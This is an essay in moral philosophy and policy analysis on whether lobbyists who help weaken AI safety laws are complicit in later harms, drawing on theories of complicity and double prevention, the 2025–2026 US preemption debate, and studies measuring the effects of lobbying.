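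On Gardner's view, helping makes someone complicit only if the help contributes to the wrong. Somebody who lends tools to a burglar has assisted the burglary if the burglar uses them, even if the burglar could have got in another way. If the tools make no contribution, the lender has only tried to help, which may be wrong but is not complicity. By the same reasoning, Joan is not complicit in the amendment if the senator never opened her memo and used somebody else's text. If he used her text, she contributed, even though he could have found similar wording elsewhere.

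Gardner discusses an arms dealer who uses the common excuse that if he doesn't do it, somebody else will. He thinks the excuse fails for nearly everyone who uses it. The dealer has to justify his own sales, and he can cite his competitors' sales only if he sold in order to prevent them. Joan might argue that a rival company would have drafted the deletion anyway. That would help her if she wrote her draft to prevent something worse, such as a rival amendment that also removed incident reporting, but not if she only thought of that reason afterwards.

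Kutz disagrees with Gardner that an accomplice must make a difference to the outcome. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* agrees with Gardner that complicity requires causation, but uses a different argument. Its criticism is that Kutz too quickly infers that an accomplice did not cause an outcome from the fact that the outcome did not depend on her. Lepora and Goodin describe four marksmen in a firing squad whose bullets strike a man's heart at the same instant. No single shot made the difference, but it would be strange to conclude that none of the marksmen had anything to do with his death.

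The dispute matters for fewer lobbyists than it first seems, because most of them have some effect on the campaigns they work on. It does matter for a colleague of Joan's who wrote a second memo that nobody read. Kutz would still hold him accountable for the campaign because he joined it, while Gardner would say that he tried to contribute and failed. Gardner seems right about the release, because the unread memo did nothing to bring it about. But the colleague would be wrong to think that the campaign had nothing to do with him, for the reason Kutz gives.

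### How much blame: Lepora and Goodin's factors

Gardner and Kutz mainly ask who counts as an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, also ask how much blame each accomplice deserves. They set a low threshold for complicity. A person is complicit if her contribution was neither involuntary nor accidental, and if she knew or should have known both that she was contributing and that the other person's act was wrong. A contribution that might have mattered is enough, a point they repeat in a later précis of the same title (2017). Their example is a back-up assassin, who is complicit even if the first assassin's gun works. Gardner would not count her as an accomplice unless her presence helped the first assassin in some way.

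Crossing the threshold only gives a person a case to answer. For the amount of blame, Lepora and Goodin offer a formula with four factors: how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for her contribution, how large the contribution is, and how far she shares the principal's purpose. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the formula out as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

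The badness of a wrong is separate from how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam deserves more blame, because Jim acted under duress. In Joan's case, the wrong is the release of a model that could cripple hospitals, which is very bad. Suppose a product manager approved the release because the chief executive threatened to sack him. His excuse would reduce his own blame, but not Joan's.

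Responsibility has three parts: voluntariness, knowledge of the contribution and knowledge of the wrong. Joan acted voluntarily, since she could have asked to work on another bill and nobody made her suggest a full deletion. She knew what deleting the duty would do. Her knowledge of the wrong is less certain. She knew about the fault, but when she wrote the draft, nobody had decided to release the model without fixing it. Lepora and Goodin also hold people responsible for what they could and should have found out, and Joan could have asked the engineers whether the launch would wait for a fix. If she had never seen the test report and had no means of learning about the fault, she would bear no responsibility or blame for the reckless release.

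Lepora and Goodin divide the contribution factor into more parts than the others. An act is definitely essential to a wrong if it is part of the wrong or if the wrong could not happen without it. It is potentially essential if the wrong requires it on some possible paths but not on others. Its centrality is the share of all possible paths to the wrong, weighted by probability, on which it is essential. Suppose that before the vote there was a 30 per cent chance that the faulty model would come out unaudited because the senate adopted Joan's draft, a 10 per cent chance that this would happen through a rival's amendment, and a 10 per cent chance that the audit duty would survive and the company would evade it. Joan's draft was essential only on the first path, so its centrality was 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. The percentages are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate, but they show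 why a contribution can be substantial without being indispensable. The probabilities must be those estimated before the event, because Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what the person could have expected when she did it.

Proximity is the act's place in the chain of causes. The more choices and accidents lie between an act and the wrong, the less certain the act is to lead to the wrong, and the less responsible the person is. This lowers Joan's responsibility, because the senator had to move her amendment, the legislature had to pass it, the governor had to sign the bill, and the executives had to decide on the release.

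An irreversible act can weigh heavily against someone even when it is distant from the harm, because it may lock in everything that follows. Joan's act did not lock in the harm, since the legislature could have restored the audit duty the following year, and the company could have hired an auditor at any time before the launch. If the amendment had also barred the state from requiring audits for ten years, irreversibility would weigh much more heavily against her.

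Temporality concerns whether the act came before or after the wrong, and Joan's came before. Later acts can still contribute to a continuing practice, so if she wrote a statement defending unaudited releases after the attack, she might be contributing to another attack.

A person's planning role depends on whether she makes a plan or follows one. Joan was a plan-maker in the campaign, since deleting the duty was her idea, but she had no part in planning the release. Lepora and Goodin argue that a scientist who designs a weapons programme and a technician who builds one component to order are both complicit, but play very different roles. Responsiveness is how far a person adjusts her work to what the others are doing so that the plan succeeds. If Joan rewrote the memo twice to meet the senator's doubts, she was more responsive than if she sent it and forgot about it.

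Shared purpose also has three parts: how far the accomplice's purposes overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them, and how far they guided her actions. This factor applies poorly to reckless wrongs. Neither Joan nor the executives wanted anyone to attack a hospital. The executives wanted to launch on time. If Joan wanted that too, but would have accepted a delay to fix the fault, she shared an innocent purpose with people who pursued it recklessly. A colleague who wanted the audits gone so that nobody outside the company would discover the fault shared a much worse purpose.

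The formula multiplies everything else by responsibility, so someone who could not have known about the wrong deserves no blame under it, however important her contribution. It also multiplies badness by contribution, so a small contribution to a catastrophe can outweigh a large contribution to a minor harm. A contribution one hundredth as large to something a thousand times as bad counts ten times as much. This is the best reason to take remote contributions seriously when a safety rule concerns mass casualties. The second half of the sum, which covers shared purpose, oddly leaves out badness. Unless the measure of shared purpose already accounts for how bad the purpose is, sharing a murderer's aims would add no more blame than sharing a shoplifter's.

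Under the formula, Joan deserves much less blame than the executives, but more than the lobbyist if he carried the draft without knowing about the fault. The wrong was grave and her draft was fairly central to it, but the release was several decisions away, and she neither planned it nor knew it would happen.

### Complicit, but possibly justified

The formula measures only *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame for the contribution before considering what might justify it. Lepora and Goodin apply it to the aid agencies that ran camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. The agencies knew that the militias responsible for the genocide were diverting aid and using the refugees as human shields. They were therefore complicit in that abuse, but Lepora and Goodin think they were still right to give medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic. A policy employee might be in a similar position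 if she gave up an audit duty because the bill, which also contained an incident-reporting rule, would otherwise have failed. Joan has no such justification, since her manager would have settled for a narrower duty.

Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the same framework to doctors at fertility clinics that push expensive extra treatments without good evidence that they work. The doctors didn't design the policy, but most of the treatments need a doctor, so a doctor who provides them is complicit. A doctor who refuses to provide them but keeps quiet about colleagues who do is guilty of acquiescence, not complicity. The same would be true of somebody in Joan's office who worked only on chip exports but knew about the audit amendment. Stanbury and colleagues conclude that a complicit employee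 must respond in some real way, though reducing her own part or openly raising concerns can be enough. Joan could have asked about the fix during the year between the vote and the launch.

### The senator's free choice

Joan could object that the senator was a free adult who heard both sides and made up his own mind. Lawyers call such a decision an intervening act. The legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré separated causes from background conditions. For example, a dropped match causes a fire, but the oxygen in the room is a background condition because it is normally there. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* explains that, on their view, a third party's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is "free, voluntary and informed". The senator's vote appears to qualify. If it does, Joan's memo becomes a background condition. The executives and the gang also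 made free choices after the senator voted.

This objection is right that a persuaded legislator remains responsible for his vote, but his responsibility does not cancel the lobbyist's. Gardner gives the example of a man who pays a hitman to kill an enemy. The hitman acts freely and knows what he is doing, so he is the killer and his client is not. But the client still caused him to kill. The hitman's free choice makes the client an accomplice instead of a killer, but it does not excuse the client. Criminal law has long held accomplices responsible too. A statute of 1861, quoted by Kaiserman (2021) in *Against Accomplice Liability*, allows courts to punish as a principal offender anyone who shall "aid, abet, counsel, or procure" a serious offence, although Kaiserman himself wants to abolish accomplice liability. Blomberg goes further than Gardner and argues that, in some cases, one person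 is to blame for another's action in the same way as for the results of her own.

Writing a memo is very different from hiring a killer, so cases about advisers are a better test. Suppose a financial adviser persuades a trustee to lend some orphans' inheritance to his own failing business. The trustee understands what he is doing and nobody has pressured him, but the adviser is complicit because she urged him to do something they both knew was wrong. In another case, she recommends a sensible fund and explains the risks, the trustee invests, and the market collapses. She is not complicit, because the trustee did nothing wrong. He chose equally freely in both cases, so his freedom can't be what clears her in the second.

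The objection is stronger for the release, because Joan urged the senator to delete the audit duty but never urged anyone to launch a dangerous model. Gardner argues that a later act breaks the causal connection only if it is abnormal. Releasing a model without an audit was not abnormal once the duty had gone, because the company wanted the duty removed so that it could do this. Releasing a model with a known and dangerous fault could be abnormal, depending on the company's record. If the company had always fixed such faults before a launch, Joan could reasonably have relied on it to do so again, and the executives' decision would largely relieve her of responsibility. She could not reasonably have relied on it to fix them if it had already released two models with known faults. The law also leaves room for judgement. According to CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, courts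 ask how independent the later event was of the original wrongdoing and are often guided by common sense and policy.

The gang's free choice is a weaker excuse for the lobbyist. The gang's members are the worst wrongdoers in the story, but the test report had warned of this kind of attack, and outside audits exist partly because criminals make such choices. Another question is whether removing a safeguard causes harm or merely fails to stop it. Philosophers call these cases double prevention, because someone prevents something that would itself have prevented a harm.

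The objection also requires the senator's choice to be informed. He had heard good arguments on both sides, but he had not seen the test report, which contained the most important fact. Joan told him no lies, and keeping a confidential report to herself may or may not have been deception. Either way, she can't rely on his judgement to clear her when she knew something that might well have changed it. The objection would be much stronger if the company had published the report or the senator's own experts had found the fault. Pressure on the senator would weaken it, because a senator who votes out of fear of losing his seat is not choosing freely in the relevant sense.

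Collins and de Haan's *Interconnected Blameworthiness* distinguishes the degree of a person's blame from its scope, meaning the range of other people's contributions that it covers. The scope grows with shared intentions, influence over the others and common knowledge. Joan and her manager had all three. She influenced the senator, but they did not both know about the fault. She had no influence over the executives, though they shared her knowledge of the fault and perhaps her wish for an early launch. Her blame therefore extends most easily to what her colleagues did in the campaign.

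Governor Newsom and Senator Wiener each made free choices about SB 1047, and lobbyists had a more visible effect on Wiener's. On Gardner's view, OpenAI's policy staff were not complicit in Newsom's veto, even if it was wrong, provided that he vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave, which were not OpenAI's, and that nothing else OpenAI did affected him. Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's requests in the August text. Unless he was wrong to accept them, Anthropic's staff contributed to a change in the bill without being complicit in any wrong at that step. To hold either company's staff responsible for a later harm, a critic would still have to identify a particular reckless release that the lost rule or provision would have prevented.

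## Is blocking a safeguard the same as causing the harm? Federal preemption of state laws

A lobbyist who defeats a safety rule prevents something that would have prevented harm, which philosophers call double prevention. They disagree about whether this is a way of causing harm or only of allowing it. The answer affects how strong the lobbyist's reasons must be, because most people think causing harm takes more to justify than allowing it.

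*Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023) quotes a standard example from the philosopher Ned Hall. During a war, Billy is flying to bomb an enemy target. An enemy pilot, Newt, is on patrol and about to receive orders to shoot Billy down when a fault makes Newt's plane explode. Billy flies on and destroys the target. Newt would have stopped him if not for the fault, but it sounds wrong to say that the fault blew up the target.

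Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* argues that there are two kinds of causation. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event produces another if it helps bring the other about. The target's destruction depended on the fault in Newt's plane, but was produced by Billy's bombs.

### When double prevention is causation

Skow reviews three arguments against treating double prevention as causation. First, a cause should be linked to its effect by a series of neighbouring events, but Newt's plane can explode a long way from Billy's, and nothing passes between them. Second, a cause of an event's cause should also be a cause of the event. If Suzy drops a branch above a bottle and Billy trips while running to catch it, his running caused the trip. If the trip caused the bottle to break, then Billy helped to break the bottle by running to save it, which is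 absurd. Third, the link between the fault and the bombing is Newt's attack, which never happened, and many philosophers deny that a non-event can cause anything.

Guns are the best evidence on the other side. In many guns, a catch holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the catch, and the spring drives the striker into the cartridge. Firing such a gun is therefore double prevention, yet nobody thinks that a gunman merely allows his victim to die.

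Skow's solution is to count double prevention as causation only if the safeguard had already begun to work. The catch was already holding the spring back, so pulling the trigger interrupted a working safeguard. Newt had not begun to stop Billy, so the fault in his plane only blocked a safeguard that might have started later.

Skow applies this to the real case of Judge Tally, who heard that the Skelton brothers were riding to another town to kill a man named Ross. Somebody had sent Ross a telegram to warn him. Tally telegraphed the operator not to deliver it, the operator obeyed, and the brothers killed Ross. On Skow's view, Tally did not cause the death, because the warning had not yet held the killers back and Tally only blocked it.

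Like a lobbyist, Tally acted by sending a message to someone else, who then decided what to do. Gardner holds that every accomplice contributes causally to the wrong. If Skow is right about causation, Gardner would have to say that Tally was not an accomplice to the murder, which is very hard to believe. Hall's distinction between dependence and production avoids this conclusion. Assuming that the warning would have saved Ross, his death depended on Tally's telegram, and that seems enough to make Tally complicit even if the telegram did not produce the death. Likewise, a lobbyist who blocks a bill can't clear herself just by pointing out that the bill never took effect.

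### Whose safeguard it is

Philippa Foot, whose work began the modern debate, thought that people do harm if they start a harmful sequence of events or keep it going when it would have stopped, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. They merely allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove a barrier that would have stopped it, which she called enabling. Doing harm violates a right against interference, which Foot considered generally stronger than the right to be helped. On the usual reading, anyone who removes a safeguard only allows the harm, though the encyclopedia's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* records a dispute over whether Foot meant this to cover every barrier.

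Foot's classification is a weaker defence for AI companies than it first appears. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* quotes her as saying that a sequence we merely allow is one that "did not start by our agency". A company that gets a safety rule removed and then releases a dangerous model has started the harmful sequence itself. Its lobbyist can more plausibly say that she only removed a barrier, because other people built and released the model, but she removed it on the company's behalf.

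In his 1993 article *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, Jeff McMahan examined cases in which someone removes life-saving aid or protection. In one, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. In another, the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the jumper while the firefighter only lets him die, although both remove the same net.

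According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan holds that removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and if it either still needs that person's support or has not yet started to work. On this view, a man who stops his accountant from giving a tenth of his own income to a starving village lets the villagers die.

McMahan's enemy is a problem for anyone who uses Skow's distinction as a moral guide. The net had not begun to break the jumper's fall, so by Skow's definition the enemy blocked a rescue and did not cause the death. Most people would still call him a killer. It seems to matter more that the net was not his to take. The philosopher Samuel Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five people would only be allowing one to die. This reply could help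 defend lobbyists, who rarely want anyone to get hurt, but it is strongest when removing the safeguard saves other people.

Matthew Hanser puts these cases in a third category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is normally no worse than letting them die, but is worse if what they need to survive doesn't belong to the person who takes it away. Hanser and McMahan therefore classify the enemy's act differently but largely agree about how bad it is. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also treat removing barriers as a separate category. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

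Even the most lenient of these views helps only a lobbyist who has a justification. Warren Quinn argued that doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it, but that letting someone die without justification can be just as bad as killing someone without justification. If a lobbyist knowingly removed a vital safeguard only to protect a launch date, it would hardly matter whether she did harm or allowed it.

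### Three nets

A company runs a zip line down a gorge and over several towns. Now and then a harness slips. Vera handles the company's relations with local governments.

The town of Alder has hung a net under the line. Vera takes it down one night because it spoils the view, and the next day a rider falls and dies. On McMahan's account, she has done harm, because she removed protection that somebody else provided. On Hanser's account, what she did is worse than letting the rider die, because the net was not hers. Nobody was falling when she removed it, but that does not excuse her. Some riders may have chosen that stretch because of the net.

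Birch has no net, but its council is about to buy one. Vera tells the council that the money would do more good if it paid for extra harness inspections. The council agrees, and a rider later dies in a fall that a net would have made harmless. Both the money and the decision were the council's, so if Vera's argument was honest and reasonable, she may have done nothing wrong. But if the council owed riders a net, perhaps because it had promised them one, she helped persuade it to neglect that duty. The company may also owe its riders a net, whatever the council decides.

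Vera then persuades the provincial government to ban nets in every town along the gorge. Cedar has to take its net down, and Dunmore has to give up the one it was saving for. Cedar's case is much like Alder's, except that Vera now acts through a lawful authority. Dunmore ends up without a net, as Birch did, but nobody persuaded its council. After a fatal fall, Birch can change its mind at the next meeting, while Dunmore has to wait for the province to lift the ban.

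The three stories differ in whether a net was in place, whose it was and whether anybody owed it to the riders. Skow discusses a test from the legal philosopher Michael Moore that addresses the last of these. Under this test, removing protection is morally on a par with allowing harm if doing so only returns people to where they would have been without the protection, and if leaving them there from the start would have been permissible. Taking down Cedar's net meets the first condition, but it fails the second if the town owed riders a net.

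### From nets to laws

A blocked bill such as SB 1047 resembles the net that Birch never bought, because California had no such rule in force and the decision belonged to its legislature and governor. To blame the bill's opponents, critics therefore have to show that the opponents argued dishonestly or should have known the state owed its residents this protection. A state plausibly owes people reasonable protection against mass casualties, but not necessarily any particular audit requirement.

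Overriding a law in force, such as California's SB 53, is closer to removing Cedar's net. The law belongs to the state, not to the companies it binds, and other people may already rely on what it requires those companies to publish. Overriding it could even be causation in Skow's sense. Suppose a developer is delaying a model's release until it has met a legal duty, and Congress abolishes the duty, so the developer releases the model. The law was already holding the model back, like the catch in the gun.

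A ban on future laws resembles Dunmore's situation. It blocks good and bad rules alike, including rules against dangers that nobody has discovered yet, though it can seem the mildest of the three because nobody loses a protection they already have. A lobbyist who fought SB 1047 could say that she had read the bill and thought it was bad. That defence is not available to someone who lobbies for a ban on laws that have not been written, so she has to argue that the states should not be making these rules at all.

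### The preemption fight, 2025–2026

AI companies and their trade groups made that argument throughout 2025. In March, OpenAI included preemption in its list of priorities for the White House, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz complained of a patchwork of state laws. In November, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

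On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which had been the companies' best chance of blocking those laws through Congress. President Trump then turned to executive action, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme.

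The administration also tried to stop state bills before they passed. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate about HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The letter called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. On 20 March, the White House published a framework for legislation that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard".

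xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the Act with a law based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The timing suggests that the lawsuits put pressure on Colorado, but it doesn't prove that they caused the change.

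Congress returned to the subject on 4 June with a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names its sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it in court to get state laws struck down.

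On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC responded that the agency had no authority to override state law.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, and set rules for the businesses and people who use AI. The word "new" suggests that existing state laws might survive, but it could also refer to any duty that federal law does not already impose.

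In November 2026, the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress for the term beginning in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought states might still act faster than Congress. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act, replacing the limit on state laws with what she calls "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protected people more than the federal one. She said in a news release, carried by Targeted News Service, that the full text would follow.

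At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah bill's author, Doug Fiefia, criticised a three-year provision at a panel in Washington on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith places the provision in the FRONTIER Act, but the outlet's other articles attribute it to the June draft.

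### Is one national standard better?

A developer usually wants to offer the same model everywhere, so it has to comply with every state's laws. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told the December panel that state laws can conflict. Some require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do so. States may also define AI products differently, and small firms may leave a state because they can't afford to comply with its rules. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 state AI bills that CCIA counted in 2025. There is also a democratic argument for preemption, because if California is large enough to set the rules for the whole country, people in Ohio have to live with laws that nobody they elected voted for.

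The argument about conflicting laws is much weaker for the safety rules mainly in dispute. A developer can meet several incident-reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one, and it can usually write a safety plan that satisfies the strictest state. Small firms have little to fear from a rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, said at the panel that a strong federal law could leave real contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption, under which a state rule gives way only where it conflicts with a federal one. CCIA's $600 billion figure is also weak support for the argument. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

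Uniformity is also no reason to prefer a weak rule, since fifty states could follow one strict standard as easily as a lax one. Schruers told the panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. A company that agrees with him should be willing to accept demanding federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules. If its policy staff ask for preemption and then oppose every federal duty meant to go with it, uniformity is probably not their main goal.

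Preemption has very different effects depending on what Congress puts in place of the state laws:

| Federal measure | State with a stricter law | State with a weaker law or none |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal rule | Loses its law | Gains nothing and cannot act |
| Ceiling | Falls to the federal level | Rises to the federal level |
| Floor | Keeps its law | Rises to the federal level |

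If the province hung a stronger net under the whole zip line and then told the towns to remove theirs so that the ropes didn't tangle, riders would be safer everywhere. Vera would have done nothing wrong by lobbying for that. McMahan's firefighter is in a similar position when he moves his net to save more people. But if the province took the towns' nets down first and only promised to hang its own, Vera would be responsible for anyone who fell in the meantime.

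The June draft fell between these two cases. Its audits would have gone further than SB 53's disclosure duties, so Californians would have gained something. But for three years, no state could have acted on a danger in AI development that the auditors missed. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A policy employee could still have supported it in good faith if she had reason to think that federal audits would prevent more harm than state laws over the same three years. She could not have defended the 2025 moratorium that way if she expected no federal rule to come with it.

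### Taking away the power to legislate

Suppose nobody ever falls at Dunmore. The ban on nets has then hurt no one, but the townspeople might still feel wronged because a company's agent took away their say over a danger in their own town. If they are right, a policy employee who lobbies for preemption can do wrong even if no AI system ever causes harm as a result.

The complaint is weaker against Congress than it looks. The US Constitution lets federal law override state law, and the people of every state elect members of Congress. States have no general right to make the final decision on AI policy, and asking Congress to use its lawful power does not by itself wrong anyone. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

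It has more force when a state loses its power without a vote in Congress. Writing about the December order, Butler said the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The administration takes a broader view of federal power, and the courts may have to decide. But a state that drops a law because it fears a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money has given up some of its power to govern, even though Congress never voted to take it away. A company lobbyist who asks for that pressure can't defend it by saying the people's representatives chose it.

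The length of a ban also matters. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from responding to new evidence until 2035, unless Congress changed its mind. Lepora and Goodin's point about irreversible acts applies because a long ban prevents the usual remedy for a bad decision, which is to pass a better law. In Utah, the White House helped defeat HB 286, but Fiefia won a seat in the state senate and plans to bring the bill back. A moratorium would have kept him from passing it even after he won.

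A floor avoids most of this, because it only stops states from protecting people less than federal law does. But Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose federal law requires yearly audits, while a state requires no audits but wants companies to report incidents within a day. The state's law is stricter in one way and looser in another. If a court or agency had to compare the two laws as a whole, a lobbyist who had failed to persuade Congress to set a ceiling could try to get much of the same result there.

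## How much difference lobbying makes

In Joan's case, the audit requirement disappeared because the senator used her draft. Nobody knows this much about a real bill. To blame a lobbyist for harm, a critic needs some estimate of her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her. Such estimates are hard to make, partly because companies have no reason to lobby against bills that will fail anyway. Suppose a company opposes ten bills that could go either way, five of which pass, and ignores ten hopeless ones, all of which fail. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that the company's opposition helps bills pass.

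The effect of lobbying is also hard to measure because opponents respond to each other. If a company hires ten lobbyists and a safety group responds by hiring ten of its own, their efforts may cancel out. The money will then look wasted, even though either side might have lost if it hadn't lobbied. And a legislator who meets a lobbyist and votes as she wanted may have made up his mind years earlier.

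### Studies of lobbying in general

Research based on famous cases makes lobbying look more powerful than it usually is. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues therefore chose issues at random for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew organisations from federal lobbying disclosures, with the most active ones most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each what she had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade relations with China to what Medicaid pays clinical social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

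In a study of 98 policy issues, policy had not changed on almost seven in ten after two years, or on six in ten after four. A side's total resources had no statistically significant correlation with whether it got what it wanted. One reason is that rich organisations usually faced other rich organisations, and only 19 of the issues had a large imbalance in resources. Another is that many officials had already taken sides. About 40 per cent of the advocates in the study worked for the government, and there were very few neutral decision-makers to persuade.

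Money can help a group stop a rule. Baumgartner and colleagues compared each side's resources with those of its opponents. Defenders of existing policy had a 76 per cent chance of keeping it for two years if they were at the 20th percentile of relative resources, and a 94 per cent chance at the 80th. For challengers, the chance of winning some change rose from 17 to 32 per cent between the same percentiles. Both effects had faded after four years.

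It is therefore easier for a lobbyist to oppose a new safety rule, and money makes it easier still. Federal preemption is harder to win because Congress has to change the law, and the companies that wanted it lost by 99 votes to 1 in 2025.

The president's position mattered more than money. When the administration wanted change, the chance that existing policy would survive for two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent, although the study included only twelve such issues. Other limits of the study matter for AI. It covered federal issues, most of them involving Congress, and may have missed fights entirely within agencies. It also shows which factors were correlated with success, not which caused it. In a review of the book, Yackee (2010) wanted to know more about what determines whether policy changes.

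Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, tried to estimate how lobbying affected the Waxman-Markey bill, a failed attempt to set up a trading system for US greenhouse gas emissions. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14 per cent of all lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010, according to the University of Chicago's *Lessons Learned from the Last Major U.S. Climate Bill*.

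Meng and Rode used a prediction market in which traders bet on whether the Waxman–Markey bill would pass. They looked at whether each company's share price rose or fell when the odds improved, which indicated whether investors expected the company to gain or lose from the bill. They then compared these expected gains and losses with what each company spent on lobbying, and used a game-theoretic model to interpret the pattern. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, they estimated that the bill had a 42 per cent chance of passing, and would have had a 55 per cent chance without any lobbying. The expected winners outspent the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective.

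The 13-point drop represented an expected social cost of $60 billion in climate damage, roughly eighty times what the companies spent. This estimate implies that the bill would have prevented about $460 billion of damage if passed, and that lobbying made its passage 13 percentage points less likely.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the traders' odds and the model, and it covers only publicly listed companies. It can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2009 without the lobbyists. A similar study of an AI safety bill would be harder still, because economists have a standard way to price a tonne of carbon dioxide but no agreed way to price a small change in the risk of an AI catastrophe.

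### Studies of AI companies

Research on AI lobbying has so far mostly described how companies seek influence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other policy experts. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that industry shaped which problems policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and control over the information that policymakers receive in 9.

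Most of the experts worried that industry would make regulation too weak, but most did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so defeating a bad rule does not count as capture. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the main fight over SB 1047, and no interviewee then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts show how many experts had noticed a method, but they are weak evidence of how well it works.

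Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For a given length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This does not fit one theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material nobody else can match.

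This is evidence against one way that companies might gain influence, but it doesn't show that they lack influence. A company that can meet officials in private has less need to submit a heavily footnoted public comment. The wider research on comments is also divided. According to Tran and colleagues, several studies found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

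Another 2026 study identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in news articles about AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can reveal tactics but are a poor measure of how often they succeed, because journalists have little reason to report a meeting that changed nothing. None of these three studies gives an estimate for an AI bill comparable to Meng and Rode's 13 points.

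### Did lobbying cause the SB 1047 veto?

There is a simple case for thinking that lobbying led to the veto of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed or criticised the bill. Once the legislature had passed it, they had only the governor left to persuade, and he vetoed it in September 2024. Baumgartner and colleagues' results also suggest that well-funded defenders of existing law usually win.

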